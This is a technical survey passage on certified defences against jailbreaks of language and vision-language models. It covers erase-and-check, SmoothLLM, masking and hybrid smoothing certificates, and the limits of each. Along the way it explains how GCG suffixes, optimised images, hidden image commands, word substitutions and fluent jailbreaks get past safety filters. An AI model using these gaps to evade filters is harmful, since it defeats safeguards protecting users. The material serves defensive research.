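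Suppose a model is about to refuse, and the token "Sorry" leads every other token by 10 points. A certified cosine similarity of 0.7 allows features of length 1 to move by up to 0.77. If each token's score has Lipschitz constant L, the lead can shrink by up to 2 × 0.77 × L. "Sorry" is therefore guaranteed to stay in front only if L is below about 6.5, and the guarantee covers only that one token.

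*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows that language models trained with a proven Lipschitz bound are far from that range when they perform as well as standard ones. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly on internet text. Matching the 39.4% of a standard model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, the guarantee would cover changes of only about 5 × 10⁻²⁶⁴ in the example's features. The model's true sensitivity is surely far smaller than 10²⁶⁴, but a certificate can only use a proven bound.

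One could also redesign the model. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer whose output provably changes no more than the current token's vector does, as long as the context is fixed. But when a vision-language model writes its answer, the image is part of the context, and the paper guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant for changes to the context is finite. The work is theoretical, and nobody has shown that such a design could match a modern vision-language model.

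A Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, but it would be enough to prove that the model still refuses for every feature vector within the certified angle. Bound propagation could in principle prove this. But a similarity of 0.7 allows the features to turn by 46 degrees, while the GPT-2 results described earlier concern tiny changes to each entry and rely partly on estimates. None of the work described here provides such a proof for a language model that takes images.

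A cruder system could avoid the problem by picking the best caption from a fixed list and giving the language model that caption instead of the features. If the choice of caption is certified, the language model receives the same text for every permitted picture, so its chance of giving a harmful answer cannot change. However, the model would receive only a stock description of the picture, and the COCO results suggest that few choices of caption would get a useful radius.

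Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may not cover open-ended generation. They certified the encoder and tested the rest because certifying the generated text looked too computationally demanding and too difficult. The judge-based certificates of Seferis and colleagues need no Lipschitz constant because they are based on counts of complete answers.

### Nobody tested the smoothed encoder on refusal

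Xia and colleagues tested captioning, classification and question answering, and none of these tasks involved a harmful request. Nirala and colleagues certified labels on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so their results don't cover refusal either.

The fall in attack success may not carry over to jailbreaks. All three attacks work mainly by pushing a picture's features towards those of another picture, which takes a large movement, and a smoothed encoder resists large movements. Someone who wants a model to explain how to rob a bank can use any shift in the features that makes the model comply, whatever the picture ends up resembling, and that shift may be small. If the model only just refuses a request, even a certified similarity of 0.9 might allow a large enough shift.

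A single similarity score for the whole picture can also hide a large local change. Suppose the encoder produces 100 vectors of equal length, one for each patch of the picture, and the certificate treats them as one long vector. A similarity of 0.9 then allows 10 patches to change to something unrelated while the other 90 stay the same. Ten patches may be enough for a line of text. Jain and colleagues describe attacks that hide commands to the model in images. If the commands are already in the picture when the system computes the certificate, a stable encoder will reliably pass them on.

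*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did test harmful requests. The system gives the model the original picture and nine noisy copies, and collects an answer for each. It turns the answers into vectors, sorts these into two clusters, and returns the answer nearest the centre of the larger cluster. The tests combined requests from MM-SafetyBench with an image optimised to jailbreak the model, and used a safety classifier to label the answers. Averaged over seven categories, the share of successful attacks fell from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which already refused nearly everything. On LLaVA, the share fell from 58.8% to 28.9% for illegal activity, but only from 54.1% to 45.9% for sexual content.

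*SmoothGuard* uses the noise from randomized smoothing but offers no certificate. Nine noisy copies would also be too few for one. Even if a judge labelled all nine answers harmless, the lower Clopper-Pearson limit at α = 0.001 would be 0.46, which is below one half, so the standard procedure would abstain. The clustering also doesn't account for harm. If six of the ten answers explain how to rob the bank and four refuse, the user receives one of the six because they form the larger cluster.

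## What can be certified about changes to the text prompt?

The certificates for vision-language models described so far cover changes to the picture but keep the prompt fixed. Anyone who can upload a picture can usually type a prompt too, but text is harder to certify. Pixel values can change by small amounts, so adding Gaussian noise to a picture produces similar pictures. Text changes a whole token at a time, with no intermediate steps between words such as "cake" and "bomb". Researchers have therefore built text certificates on other operations, such as deleting, masking or replacing parts of the prompt.

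### Erasing the attacker's words

Much of this work began as a response to jailbreaks that add a gibberish suffix to a harmful request. GCG, an attack published by Andy Zou and colleagues in 2023, finds such a suffix by repeatedly swapping its tokens for others that make the model more likely to comply. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence called erase-and-check. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the system flags the whole prompt.

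Suppose a harmful request has 12 tokens and the attacker appends 7. After seven deletions, exactly the original 12 tokens remain. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the system flags the attacked prompt, whichever 7 tokens the attacker chose. The same reasoning works for any suffix of up to d tokens:

$$\Pr[\text{system flags } P+S]\ \ge\ \Pr[\text{filter flags } P]\quad\text{whenever } |S|\le d,$$

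where P is a harmful prompt drawn from some collection, S is the suffix and |S| is its length in tokens.

The filter only has to recognise harmful requests in their original form, so its ordinary accuracy on them is also the certified accuracy of the system. Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, recognised 92% of the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, recognised all 120 of its test requests. They obtained these figures without running any attacks, and the figures are the same for any d.

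The certificate covers attempts to make a harmful prompt look harmless, but not the reverse, which Kumar and colleagues argue few users would want to do. Ordinary users may have harmless prompts flagged as harmful, because each shortened version the system checks is another chance for a false alarm. With d = 20, the system still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

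Some false alarms are unavoidable even with a perfect filter. If a user asks how to build a bomb shelter, erasing the last word leaves a request that the filter should flag. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to label shortened versions of safe prompts as safe, which reduces false alarms. But if this training led the filter to accept "how to build a bomb", the certificate would no longer cover that request.

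An attacker can also put the extra tokens elsewhere. The system has to erase every possible block of up to d tokens to cover one block inserted anywhere, and every possible subset of up to d tokens to cover scattered ones. Allowing for up to 6 scattered tokens takes about 60,000 checks for a 20-token prompt and about 1.3 billion for a 100-token prompt.

All of these versions assume the attacker only adds tokens. If the attacker replaces "bomb" with a code word, erasing tokens cannot restore the original request.

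### SmoothLLM and the fragile suffix

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence based on the observation that GCG suffixes easily stop working when their characters are changed. When the researchers randomly replaced 10% of a suffix's characters, the attack's success rate on two open models fell below 1%. The defence makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. A judge labels the answers, and the system returns one whose label matches the majority.

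The certificate rests on an assumption about the attack. A suffix is "k-unstable" if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and works otherwise. Suppose the prompt has n characters, of which L belong to the suffix, and each copy has c changed characters. Apart from a small correction for replacements that happen to pick the same character again, the attack fails on a single copy with probability

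$$s=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{c}}\sum_{i\ge k}\binom{L}{i}\binom{n-L}{c-i},$$

which is the chance that at least k of the changes land in the suffix. The rest of the proof, which Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), sets out in full, treats the copies as N tosses of a biased coin:

$$\Pr[\text{defence succeeds}]=\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}s^t(1-s)^{N-t}.$$

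If a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, changing 24 characters of the prompt alters about 10 in the suffix on average. At least 6 of the changes fall in the suffix in 97.8% of copies, so if k is 6, a vote over even a few copies almost always defeats the attack.

Robey and colleagues call the assumption a simplifying one, and later measurements show that it doesn't quite hold. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the success rate of GCG suffixes declines gradually as more characters are changed. Their fitted curve for random replacements on Llama 2 is 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of characters changed. According to this curve, about 4% of attacks still work after six changes, and the rate never falls below 1.3%.

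They therefore allow an attack to survive k or more changes with a probability of up to ε, which multiplies the formula for s by 1 − ε. In their example, k is 6, ε is 0.05 and the prompt has the lengths given above. Each copy defeats the attack at least 92.9% of the time, and a vote of 10 copies defeats it about 99.998% of the time. If ε were 0.5, the guarantee for the vote would fall to about 60%.

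The repaired formula is more realistic, but it still depends on an assumption about the attack. It covers every suffix that breaks easily enough, and the only way to find out whether a suffix does is to test it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from the suffixes that existing attacks produce, and assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes. An attacker could instead search for suffixes that survive these changes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Fluent jailbreaks depend little on individual characters, and *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), which audits such defences, points out that the bound for these jailbreaks falls back towards that of an undefended vote.

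### Packing the worst case into a knapsack

A certificate that assumes nothing about the attack has to start from the original prompt, as randomized smoothing does for pictures. Chen and colleagues consider three things one could certify this way. The first is that a safety filter keeps flagging a harmful prompt. The second is that the model doesn't begin its answer with "Sure", because many attacks work by forcing that first word. The third and most general is the judge-based guarantee described earlier, applied to text. They choose to certify the filter because worst-case guarantees for text are so weak.

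To find the worst case, they treat it as a knapsack problem. Each possible noisy prompt z is an item. Its weight is the probability that it arises from the original prompt x, and its value is the probability that it arises from the attacked prompt x′. We know only that the filter f flags a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. The worst filter consistent with this flags items with a total weight of p_A and the smallest possible total value:

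$$\min_{f}\ \sum_z f(z)\,p(z\mid x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_z f(z)\,p(z\mid x)=p_A.$$

The solution is to pack the items with the lowest ratio of value to weight first, and to take a fraction of the last one if it doesn't fit. For Gaussian noise, this procedure gives the half-space from the image certificates. Ruling out fractions, because a filter only answers yes or no, might give a slightly better bound, but computing that bound would in general take far too long.

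The simplest noise for text is masking, which replaces each token with a blank with probability β. Suppose an attacker changes "how do I build a bomb" to "how do I build a device". Any noisy copy of the original in which "bomb" is still visible could never have come from the attacked prompt. The worst filter flags all of these copies first, because they add nothing to the share it flags after the attack. Only copies with a blank in that position can come from both prompts, and they make up a share β of the total. If the attacker changes d tokens, all d positions have to be blank, which happens with probability β^d. The share that the filter is guaranteed to flag after the attack is therefore

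$$p_{\text{adv}}\ \ge\ p_A-(1-\beta^d).$$

The table shows the guarantee in the best case, where the filter flags every noisy copy of the original, and the share of copies it has to flag for any guarantee to hold.

| Tokens changed | Best guarantee, β = 0.1 | Must flag more than | Best guarantee, β = 0.25 | Must flag more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 1% | 99% | 6.25% | 93.75% |
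| 3 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1.56% | 98.44% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.39% | 99.61% |

With pictures, a base model that gives the leading label to only 60% of the noisy copies still gets a useful certified radius, because the noise around two similar pictures overlaps heavily. Text has less overlap at β = 0.1, so even a filter that flags 90% of the copies gets no certified radius. Heavier masking increases the overlap, but it also hides the words that make the request harmful. For a filter based on Llama 3, the average certified radius fell from 1.82 tokens at β = 0.1 to 0.94 at β = 0.5.

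One can also replace tokens with random others from the vocabulary, which Chen and colleagues call uniform noise. Any prompt can then turn into any other, so the noised versions of two prompts always overlap to some extent. They prove that for the same p_A and β, uniform noise certifies at least as large a radius as masking, unless β is extremely close to 1. But the advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows and almost disappears at about 50,000 tokens. In practice, uniform noise is also harder for a filter to handle, because nothing marks which words were replaced.

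Most filters also handle masked prompts poorly, so Chen and colleagues first use another model to restore the text, as denoised smoothing does for pictures. The restoration can introduce errors. In one of their examples, a request to hack into a corporate network became a request to log into one.

### An alarm that one copy in 22,000 can trigger

These numbers explain the choice of the filter. After two changed tokens, masking with β = 0.1 guarantees at most 1%. A guarantee that at least 1% of a model's answers are harmless would be worthless, and ruling out "Sure" as the most likely first word would take a guarantee of over 99.99%. But developers can set a filter's detection threshold τ to any value, and if they set it below 1%, a 1% guarantee is enough to ensure that the filter still flags the prompt.

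Chen and colleagues set τ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the smoothed filter flags a prompt if the underlying filter calls more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies unsafe. To choose this threshold, they made 100,000 noisy copies of each harmless question they took from MTBench, a collection used to evaluate chatbots. The underlying filter flagged none of the copies. At 99% confidence, this result is consistent with a true flagging rate of up to 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000), or 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which they used as the threshold.

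This is a reasonable way to choose a threshold, but it gives little evidence about false alarms in use. The confidence applies to each question separately, and Chen and colleagues chose and checked the threshold on the same questions. They say the result doesn't establish a false-alarm rate for harmless prompts in general. A question about household chemicals might well look dangerous in one of 22,000 garbled versions. To reduce this risk, they instructed the filter to treat unclear requests as safe.

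The low threshold is also hard to use in a running system. If an attack has pushed the share of "unsafe" labels down to τ, the system needs about 100,000 noisy copies to have a 99% chance of getting even one.

With this threshold, a GPT-4o filter under uniform noise has an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 AdvBench requests. For a typical request, an attacker can replace any two tokens and the smoothed filter will still flag it. Each certificate used a million noisy copies of the request and holds with 99% confidence. Filters based on the older model Vicuna reached about 1 token. The same method gives a certificate for SmoothLLM's character changes without assuming that attacks are fragile, though again only for a filter. With GPT-4o, this certificate covers 3.84 characters on average, far fewer than the 100 in the example above.

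The average radius depends heavily on the threshold, as Chen and colleagues show for three filters with β = 0.1:

| Detection threshold τ | Masking | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The drop to zero follows from the masking formula. At β = 0.1, changing one token reduces the guaranteed share to at most 10%, so a filter with a threshold τ of 10% would have to flag every noisy copy, which no finite sample can prove. A developer who raised τ to avoid false alarms would quickly lose the certificate.

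### What a radius of 6.41 covers

For suffix attacks, Chen and colleagues report a larger radius of 6.41 tokens, using uniform noise and a filter based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They keep the first 10 tokens of the request fixed, add 20 copies of a padding string at the end, and apply noise (β = 0.25) to everything after the first 10 tokens. The radius counts how many tokens an attacker can replace in that noisy region, so it does not guarantee that the filter withstands every suffix of six tokens.

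AdvBench requests are short, so the protected opening contains much of the harmful content and the noise falls mostly on padding. This makes it easier for the filter to keep flagging the noisy copies. On these requests, more noise increases the radius, to 11.47 at β = 0.5 and to infinity at β = 1, because the filter then receives no information about the text after the tenth token.

Chen and colleagues regard an infinite radius as misleading, because a few added words can turn "tell me how to make a bomb" into a harmless request not to answer that question. A filter that cannot take the added words into account has to flag both versions. Erase-and-check has the same problem, since it deletes the added words and finds the original request.

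### The limit that meaning sets

The last example raises the question of how large any text certificate's radius should be. Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of tokens whose content one must remove to make a prompt harmless. If a request is harmful only because it combines a dangerous action with a particular target, K is 2. Changing two tokens can then make the request harmless, and a filter that judged every prompt correctly would stop flagging it. The filter's radius could therefore be at most K − 1, which is 1 here.

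They estimated K by hand for the 50 AdvBench requests, and K − 1 averaged 2.12. The GPT-4o filter's certified radius of 2.02 is already close to this. Better mathematics could therefore increase the radius very little for short requests, because a correct filter has to change its decision after about three well-chosen edits.

Masking automatically respects this limit if the filter's decision depends only on the visible tokens. All K critical tokens are masked in a fraction β^K of the noisy copies, and a correct filter does not flag those copies. So p_A is at most 1 − β^K, but the masking formula gives a radius of K only if p_A is greater than 1 − β^K.

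But a filter can exceed the limit if another model restores the masked text. When GPT-4o did this for the Llama 3 filter, the average radius rose from 1.82 to 2.76, above the annotated limit of 2.12. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o can guess a harmful request from its context even without the critical words. If their annotations are right, the extra radius doesn't add safety, because for at least one request the system flags every version within a range that includes harmless ones.

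For longer prompts, the certified radius instead falls well below the annotated limit. Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, so that an attacker would have to change five times as many tokens to remove the harm. The annotated limit rose to 14.60, but the radius for masking reached only 6.84 at β = 0.25 and 3.88 at β = 0.1. These radii are close to the method's maximum. Because β^d must exceed τ, the radius cannot exceed 7 tokens at β = 0.25 or 4 at β = 0.1, however long the prompt is.

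The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed. Changing one token can reverse the meaning, as in the earlier example of treating and causing a burn, and rewording a request can replace nearly every token without changing what it means. Even adding "please" at the start shifts all the other tokens by one position, so a count that compares prompts position by position may treat the result as an entirely different text. Chen and colleagues do not certify insertions or deletions, and they suggest that future methods may need a measure closer to meaning.

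### Methods from 2026 and their assumptions

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tries to refine the measure. Its method shows the model a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. The certificate depends on how many tokens the attacker changes and how far each change moves the embedding, so replacing a word with one that has a similar embedding counts for less than replacing it with an unrelated one. Delattre and colleagues combine token noise and Gaussian noise in a similar way to cover text and images together.

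The guarantee for suffixes assumes a fixed length, because the method pads the prompt with dummy tokens and treats the suffix as a replacement for them. Distance between embeddings is also only a rough measure of similarity in meaning, since words with opposite meanings often occur in similar contexts and can have similar vectors. An attacker who types text can also choose a word whose embedding is far from the original's.

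Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, certify the choice between refusing and complying. They keep the system's instructions intact, hide all but k randomly chosen tokens of the user's message, and take a vote. Ordinary models handle such fragments badly, so the researchers fine-tune the model on prompts with hidden tokens. On Llama 3, this defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

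Their certificate assumes that the attacker cannot touch the system's instructions and can replace at most R of the N tokens in the message. The chance that a random selection contains none of the replaced tokens is

$$P_0=\binom{N-R}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The paper certifies R changes if the winning label leads by more than 1 − 2P₀, but this condition is too weak. Suppose a message has ten tokens and the model is given one at a time. It refuses when given any of six tokens and complies when given any of the other four, so refusal leads by 0.2. With R = 5, P₀ is one half and the lead only has to exceed zero, so the formula certifies five changes. But if an attacker replaces two of the six tokens with ones that lead to compliance, compliance wins by six votes to four.

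A valid condition is that the lead exceeds 2(1 − P₀), because every selection that contains a replaced token can switch its vote. In the example, this condition certifies no changes. It also means that the model can be given only a small part of the message. If it gets half of the tokens, P₀ is one half for a single change, so the lead would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. The formula affects the certified radii but not the measured fall in attack success.

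*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the valid condition and relaxes it. The method makes copies of the prompt with random words replaced by synonyms, and uses clustering to discard the copies whose meaning has drifted. The required lead becomes 2γ(1 − P₀), where γ, between 0 and 1, represents how stable the meaning is after the replacements.

The certificate depends on γ. For a ten-word prompt with half the words replaced in each copy, γ = 1 gives no certificate for even one changed word. With γ = 0.5, a nearly unanimous vote on enough copies certifies changes to five of the ten words. The five-word guarantee is proven only if someone has shown that γ is at most 0.5 for every permitted change, including changes an attacker chose to make the meaning unstable.

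The method also shortens the prompt before certifying it, using a language model to select the most important words. Wang and colleagues compute the radius on the shortened prompt. Changing one word in the full prompt could alter which words the model selects, and so change several words in the shortened version. A radius of two for the shortened prompt therefore doesn't necessarily cover two changes to what the user typed.

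*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extends SmoothLLM by repairing the prompt after disrupting it. The system makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes characters and words in each. It then corrects, paraphrases, summarises or translates the copies so that the model receives normal text. If most of the model's answers are refusals, the system returns one of the refusals.

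The guarantee is a theorem about voting. To make the defence succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, each copy has to lead to a refusal with probability at least

$$\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}}.$$

The theorem guarantees a 95% success rate if the model refuses each copy with a probability of at least 89% when there are 10 copies, or 62% when there are 100. It therefore shows how a fairly reliable refusal can be made very reliable, but it assumes that the model already refuses fairly reliably. It gives no certified radius around a prompt and doesn't identify which attacks meet the condition.

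Lin and colleagues then calculate how much disruption is enough, assuming that the chance of refusal rises at least in proportion to the share of the prompt disrupted. They call this rate a Lipschitz constant, which normally sets a maximum rate of change, but their argument needs a minimum. There may be no such minimum for a fluent jailbreak that keeps its meaning through disruption and repair.

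## Can changes to text and image be certified together?

Some text and images are harmful only in combination. In an example from Delattre and colleagues, the sentence "Look how many people love you" is friendly beneath a photograph of a cheering crowd but cruel beneath one of an empty desert. A safety filter should pass the sentence and the desert photograph separately but flag them together. Certifying the separate verdicts is useless here, because both are "safe". The certificate has to cover the verdict on the pair, and an attacker can change both the text and the image.

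That verdict can be certified against changes to the text with the picture fixed, and against changes to the picture with the text fixed, and still fail when both change. Suppose a filter gives the text and the picture a suspicion score each, and flags the pair if the total exceeds 4. In a cruel meme, each part scores 3, so neither is enough alone but the total is 6. If the permitted text changes can remove 1.5 points and the permitted picture changes can remove another 1.5, either attack alone leaves 4.5 and the filter still flags the meme. Both together leave 3, so the filter no longer flags it.

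### Two valid certificates that fail together

The same thing happens with smoothed filters. Delattre and colleagues give a counterexample in which noise can turn the text into only two versions, a and b. Suppose, for example, that version a appears in 80% of the noisy copies before the attack and 20% after it, while version b appears in 20% before and 80% after. Suppose also that the filter decides by majority and flags 90% of the noisy copies of the original pair.

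If the attacker changes only the text, the worst filter that fits this description flags every copy with version a and half of those with version b. After the attack it still flags 20% + 40% = 60%. If the attacker changes only the picture, by an l2 distance of one σ, the bell-curve formula guarantees that at least 61% of copies are still flagged. Both certificates are valid, but if the attacker makes both changes at once, the guaranteed share drops to 32%, and the filter may let the pair through.

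The reason is that the worst filter for the joint attack differs from the worst filter for either attack alone. It flags the noisy pairs whose probability after the attack is lowest relative to their probability before it, and this ratio depends on the text and the picture together. The attack makes version a four times rarer and version b four times more common. If it also makes a noisy picture twice as likely, the pair of that picture with version a becomes half as likely, while the pair with version b becomes eight times as likely. The worst filter therefore flags the pair with version a before the pair with version b. A fixed rule for texts combined with a fixed rule for pictures cannot reproduce this.

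In the paper's version of the example, the attack leaves one text's probability unchanged and multiplies the other's by a large number. Strictly, this is impossible, because the probabilities must add up to 1 both before and after the attack, so if one text becomes more likely, the other must become less likely. The argument still holds for any consistent choice of numbers.

### One ratio and one cut-off

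The hybrid certificate of Delattre and colleagues applies the worst-case argument to the pair as a whole. The system adds Gaussian noise to the picture and independently replaces random tokens in the text. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, the after-to-before ratio for a noisy pair is simply the product of the ratios for its parts:

$$\gamma(z_1,z_2)=\gamma_1(z_1)\,\gamma_2(z_2).$$

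Here z₁ and z₂ are the noisy text and picture, and γ₂ is the Gaussian ratio used for images. If p₁(z₁ | x₁) is the probability that noise turns the original text x₁ into z₁, then γ₁ is the same probability for the attacked text x₁′ divided by this one. The worst filter flags every noisy pair whose ratio is at most some cut-off t. If the attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the share that this filter flags before the attack is

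$$F(t)=\sum_{z_1}p_1(z_1\mid x_1)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{r}\ln\frac{t}{\gamma_1(z_1)}\right),$$

and t has to make this share equal to p_A. Since F rises steadily with t, bisection finds the answer. In the example, a cut-off of 1 gives 81%, which is too low, and a cut-off of 4 gives 94%, which is too high. Repeatedly halving the interval leads to about 2.5. The share that the filter flags after the attack is then

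$$V=\sum_{z_1}p_1(z_1\mid x_1')\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\ln\frac{t}{\gamma_1(z_1)}-\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right),$$

which gives the 32%. The pair has a certificate if V stays above the detection threshold τ for every permitted attack.

Delattre and colleagues prove that V never rises as r grows, so it is enough to check the largest permitted change to the image. For text, all suffixes of the same length lead to the same sums, so one calculation covers them all.

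Both earlier results are special cases of these formulas. If the attacker changes only the picture, every γ₁ is 1 and the formulas reduce to the Gaussian guarantee, which is 61% in the example. If the attacker changes only the text, they reduce to the knapsack problem for text, which gives 60%. Without picture noise, the worst filter had to flag exactly half of the copies with version b, because they all had the same ratio. Gaussian noise on the picture gives practically every noisy pair a different ratio, so a single cut-off is enough to define the worst filter.

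With masking instead of random replacement, the sums collapse into one line. For d changed tokens and a masking rate of β,

$$V=\beta^d\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1-p_A}{\beta^d}\right)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The factor β^d caps the guarantee even if the attacker leaves the image unchanged, as it does for text alone. Delattre and colleagues use random replacement for suffixes, but with a large vocabulary their bound is nearly equal to this one, so this formula is a good guide to their results.

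### The test on hateful memes

The filter in the main experiment is LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that reads a text, a picture and a fixed safety policy, and outputs "Safe" or "Unsafe". The attacker can append a suffix to the text and change the picture within a set l2 distance of the original, but cannot change the policy.

Delattre and colleagues built the test set from Hateful Memes, a collection of pictures with captions. They discarded every caption that the LLaVA-Guard filter flagged without its picture, used an image editor to erase the captions from the remaining pictures, and checked that the filter passed each cleaned picture alone. They kept the 400 pairs that the filter flagged when picture and caption were combined. So the filter catches all 400 before any attack, and the experiment doesn't measure how many harmful combinations it misses.

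The averages below cover 100 pairs for which at least one method could certify something. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies, with β = 0.25 and 99% confidence.

| Noise on | Average picture radius | Average suffix length |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 tokens |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 tokens |

Certifying both together appears to weaken the guarantees very little, but the two figures in the last row don't hold at the same time. The radius of 3.76 is for a suffix of one token. At the longest suffix that each pair allows, the average radius is 3.21. The figures also depend on which pairs were selected. If only those 100 pairs qualified, the average suffix length over the full 400 is about 0.8 tokens.

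The method works only for short suffixes. With σ = 0.5, 38% of pairs have a certificate for three suffix tokens combined with a picture change of 0.5, but with five or more tokens almost none do, even for a tiny picture change. Much of this limit comes from the number of samples. For five tokens, the filter must provably flag more than 99.9% of the noisy copies, so it can miss at most two of the 10,000. For six tokens, even flagging all 10,000 isn't enough, and using 100,000 copies would raise the limit only from five tokens to six.

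More text noise extends certificates to longer suffixes, but for fewer inputs. In a separate comparison, raising the text noise level β from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the average certified suffix length from 2.29 to 4 tokens and cut the share of inputs with a certificate from 82% to 59%. At β = 1, where the noise overwrites the whole suffix, the average was 8 tokens, the longest suffix the researchers tried.

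The results are much weaker if the attacker can replace words anywhere in the text. The average budget is 1.02 tokens for text alone and 0.33 for the hybrid certificate, so most pairs have no guarantee against even one replaced word combined with a change to the picture. Delattre and colleagues consider this natural for such content, since replacing "love" with "hate" in the example sentence can be enough to change how the filter classifies the pair.

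They also ran the method on the 1,680 samples of MM-SafetyBench. The filter classified just 126 of these (7.5%) as harmful only when text and image were combined. On those, the averages were similar, with a suffix length of 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37. The theorem doesn't require this kind of harm, so the method could also certify pairs that the filter flags because of the text or the image alone.

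### How much of the radius comes from the threshold?

A picture radius of nearly 4 is large compared with the ImageNet results, where certified accuracy is low even at 3. The difference is mostly due to the detection threshold, which Delattre and colleagues set to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the very low value that Chen and colleagues had chosen for text filters.

In the radius formula for pictures alone, Φ⁻¹(τ) is then −3.91. The paper does not state σ next to the averages, but it must be 1. The hybrid suffix length of 3.07 recurs in the comparison of different β, which used σ = 1, and with σ = 0.5 no picture radius could exceed 3.61. So the formula is

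$$R=\Phi^{-1}(p_A)+3.91.$$

A pair gets a radius of 3.91 if the filter flags exactly half of its noisy copies, and 3.99, the average radius, if the filter flags 53% of them.

With a majority threshold, every picture radius would shrink by 3.91, and pairs with a radius below 3.91 would lose their certificate. The new average would be about 0.08 if all the original radii were equal, and at most 1.8 if about half of them were 7.22, the largest possible, and the rest were zero. Delattre and colleagues show the majority formula in slides about the paper, but it cannot have produced these results, because it never gives a radius above 3.31 with σ = 1 and 10,000 copies.

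With a majority threshold, the joint certificate would disappear. At β = 0.25, even one suffix token caps the guaranteed share at about 25%, however reliably the filter flags the original. The combined guarantee is therefore possible at these noise settings only because the threshold is low. A low threshold is a legitimate choice for an alarm, provided that harmless pairs hardly ever set it off.

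### An attack that would beat a majority vote

To see whether attacks could break the certificate in practice, Delattre and colleagues attacked the smoothed filter on 20 pairs. Over 20 rounds, the attack alternated between improving the suffix and improving the picture, each time trying to raise the share of noisy copies that the filter calls safe. They report the outcome as "Safe%":

| Suffix length | Picture change | Safe% |
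|---|---|---|
| Certified maximum | Certified radius | 74.3 |
| Certified maximum | 1.5 times the radius | 75.3 |
| Certified maximum | 3 times the radius | 76.6 |
| 2 tokens more | Certified radius | 76.4 |
| 4 tokens more | Certified radius | 90.2 |

The paper describes Safe% in two incompatible ways. The first is the share of trials in which the smoothed probability of "safe" exceeds the decision threshold. If that threshold were the level at which the filter stops flagging, attacks within the certified limits would have succeeded in about three-quarters of trials, and the theorem would be false. The second is the smoothed probability itself, which would have to exceed 99.995% to break the certificate. Only the second description fits the theorem and the conclusion that no attack succeeded.

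On this reading, an average of about 26% of the noisy copies of an attacked pair still look unsafe, which is thousands of times the threshold. The certificate therefore holds, but it guarantees only that the unsafe share stays above that very low threshold. A filter that decided by majority would have passed a typical attacked pair, even though the attacker stayed within the certified limits.

The experiment is also a weak test of the certificate, although the proof doesn't depend on it. Each measurement used 1,000 noisy copies, and at the threshold the expected number that look unsafe is only 0.05, so even if the filter passed all 1,000, nobody could tell whether the attack had succeeded. The attack may have been poor at changing pictures, since tripling the permitted change made almost no difference.

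### The guarantee stops at the filter

The certificate applies to the filter's one-word output, "Unsafe". It extends to the stock refusal that this output triggers, but not to anything a vision-language model writes when the filter passes an image-text pair.

The same theorem could certify answers if a judge labelled them, as Seferis and colleagues do, but the guaranteed share would have to be high because users would read these answers. A single suffix token caps that share at β. To guarantee that 99% of answers stay harmless after the attacker adds one token, the noise would have to overwrite at least 99% of the suffix. The system would then ignore almost everything a user wrote there, including the honest part of a longer question.

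### MMCert removes parts of the input

Two years earlier, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, had certified joint changes in a different way. Their system doesn't add noise. It keeps a few randomly chosen elements of each part of the input, such as video frames or pixels, discards the rest, and takes a vote over many such samples. If the attacker changes r_i of the n_i elements in part i, and the system keeps k_i of them, the chance that a sample contains no changed element is

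$$P_0=\prod_i \binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k_i}.$$

Apart from a small rounding correction, the label is safe if its lead over the runner-up is at least 2(1 − P₀), as in the valid condition for hidden tokens in a prompt. The parts are easy to combine here because a sample is untouched only if every part is untouched, so the chance that the whole sample is untouched is the product of the chances for its parts.

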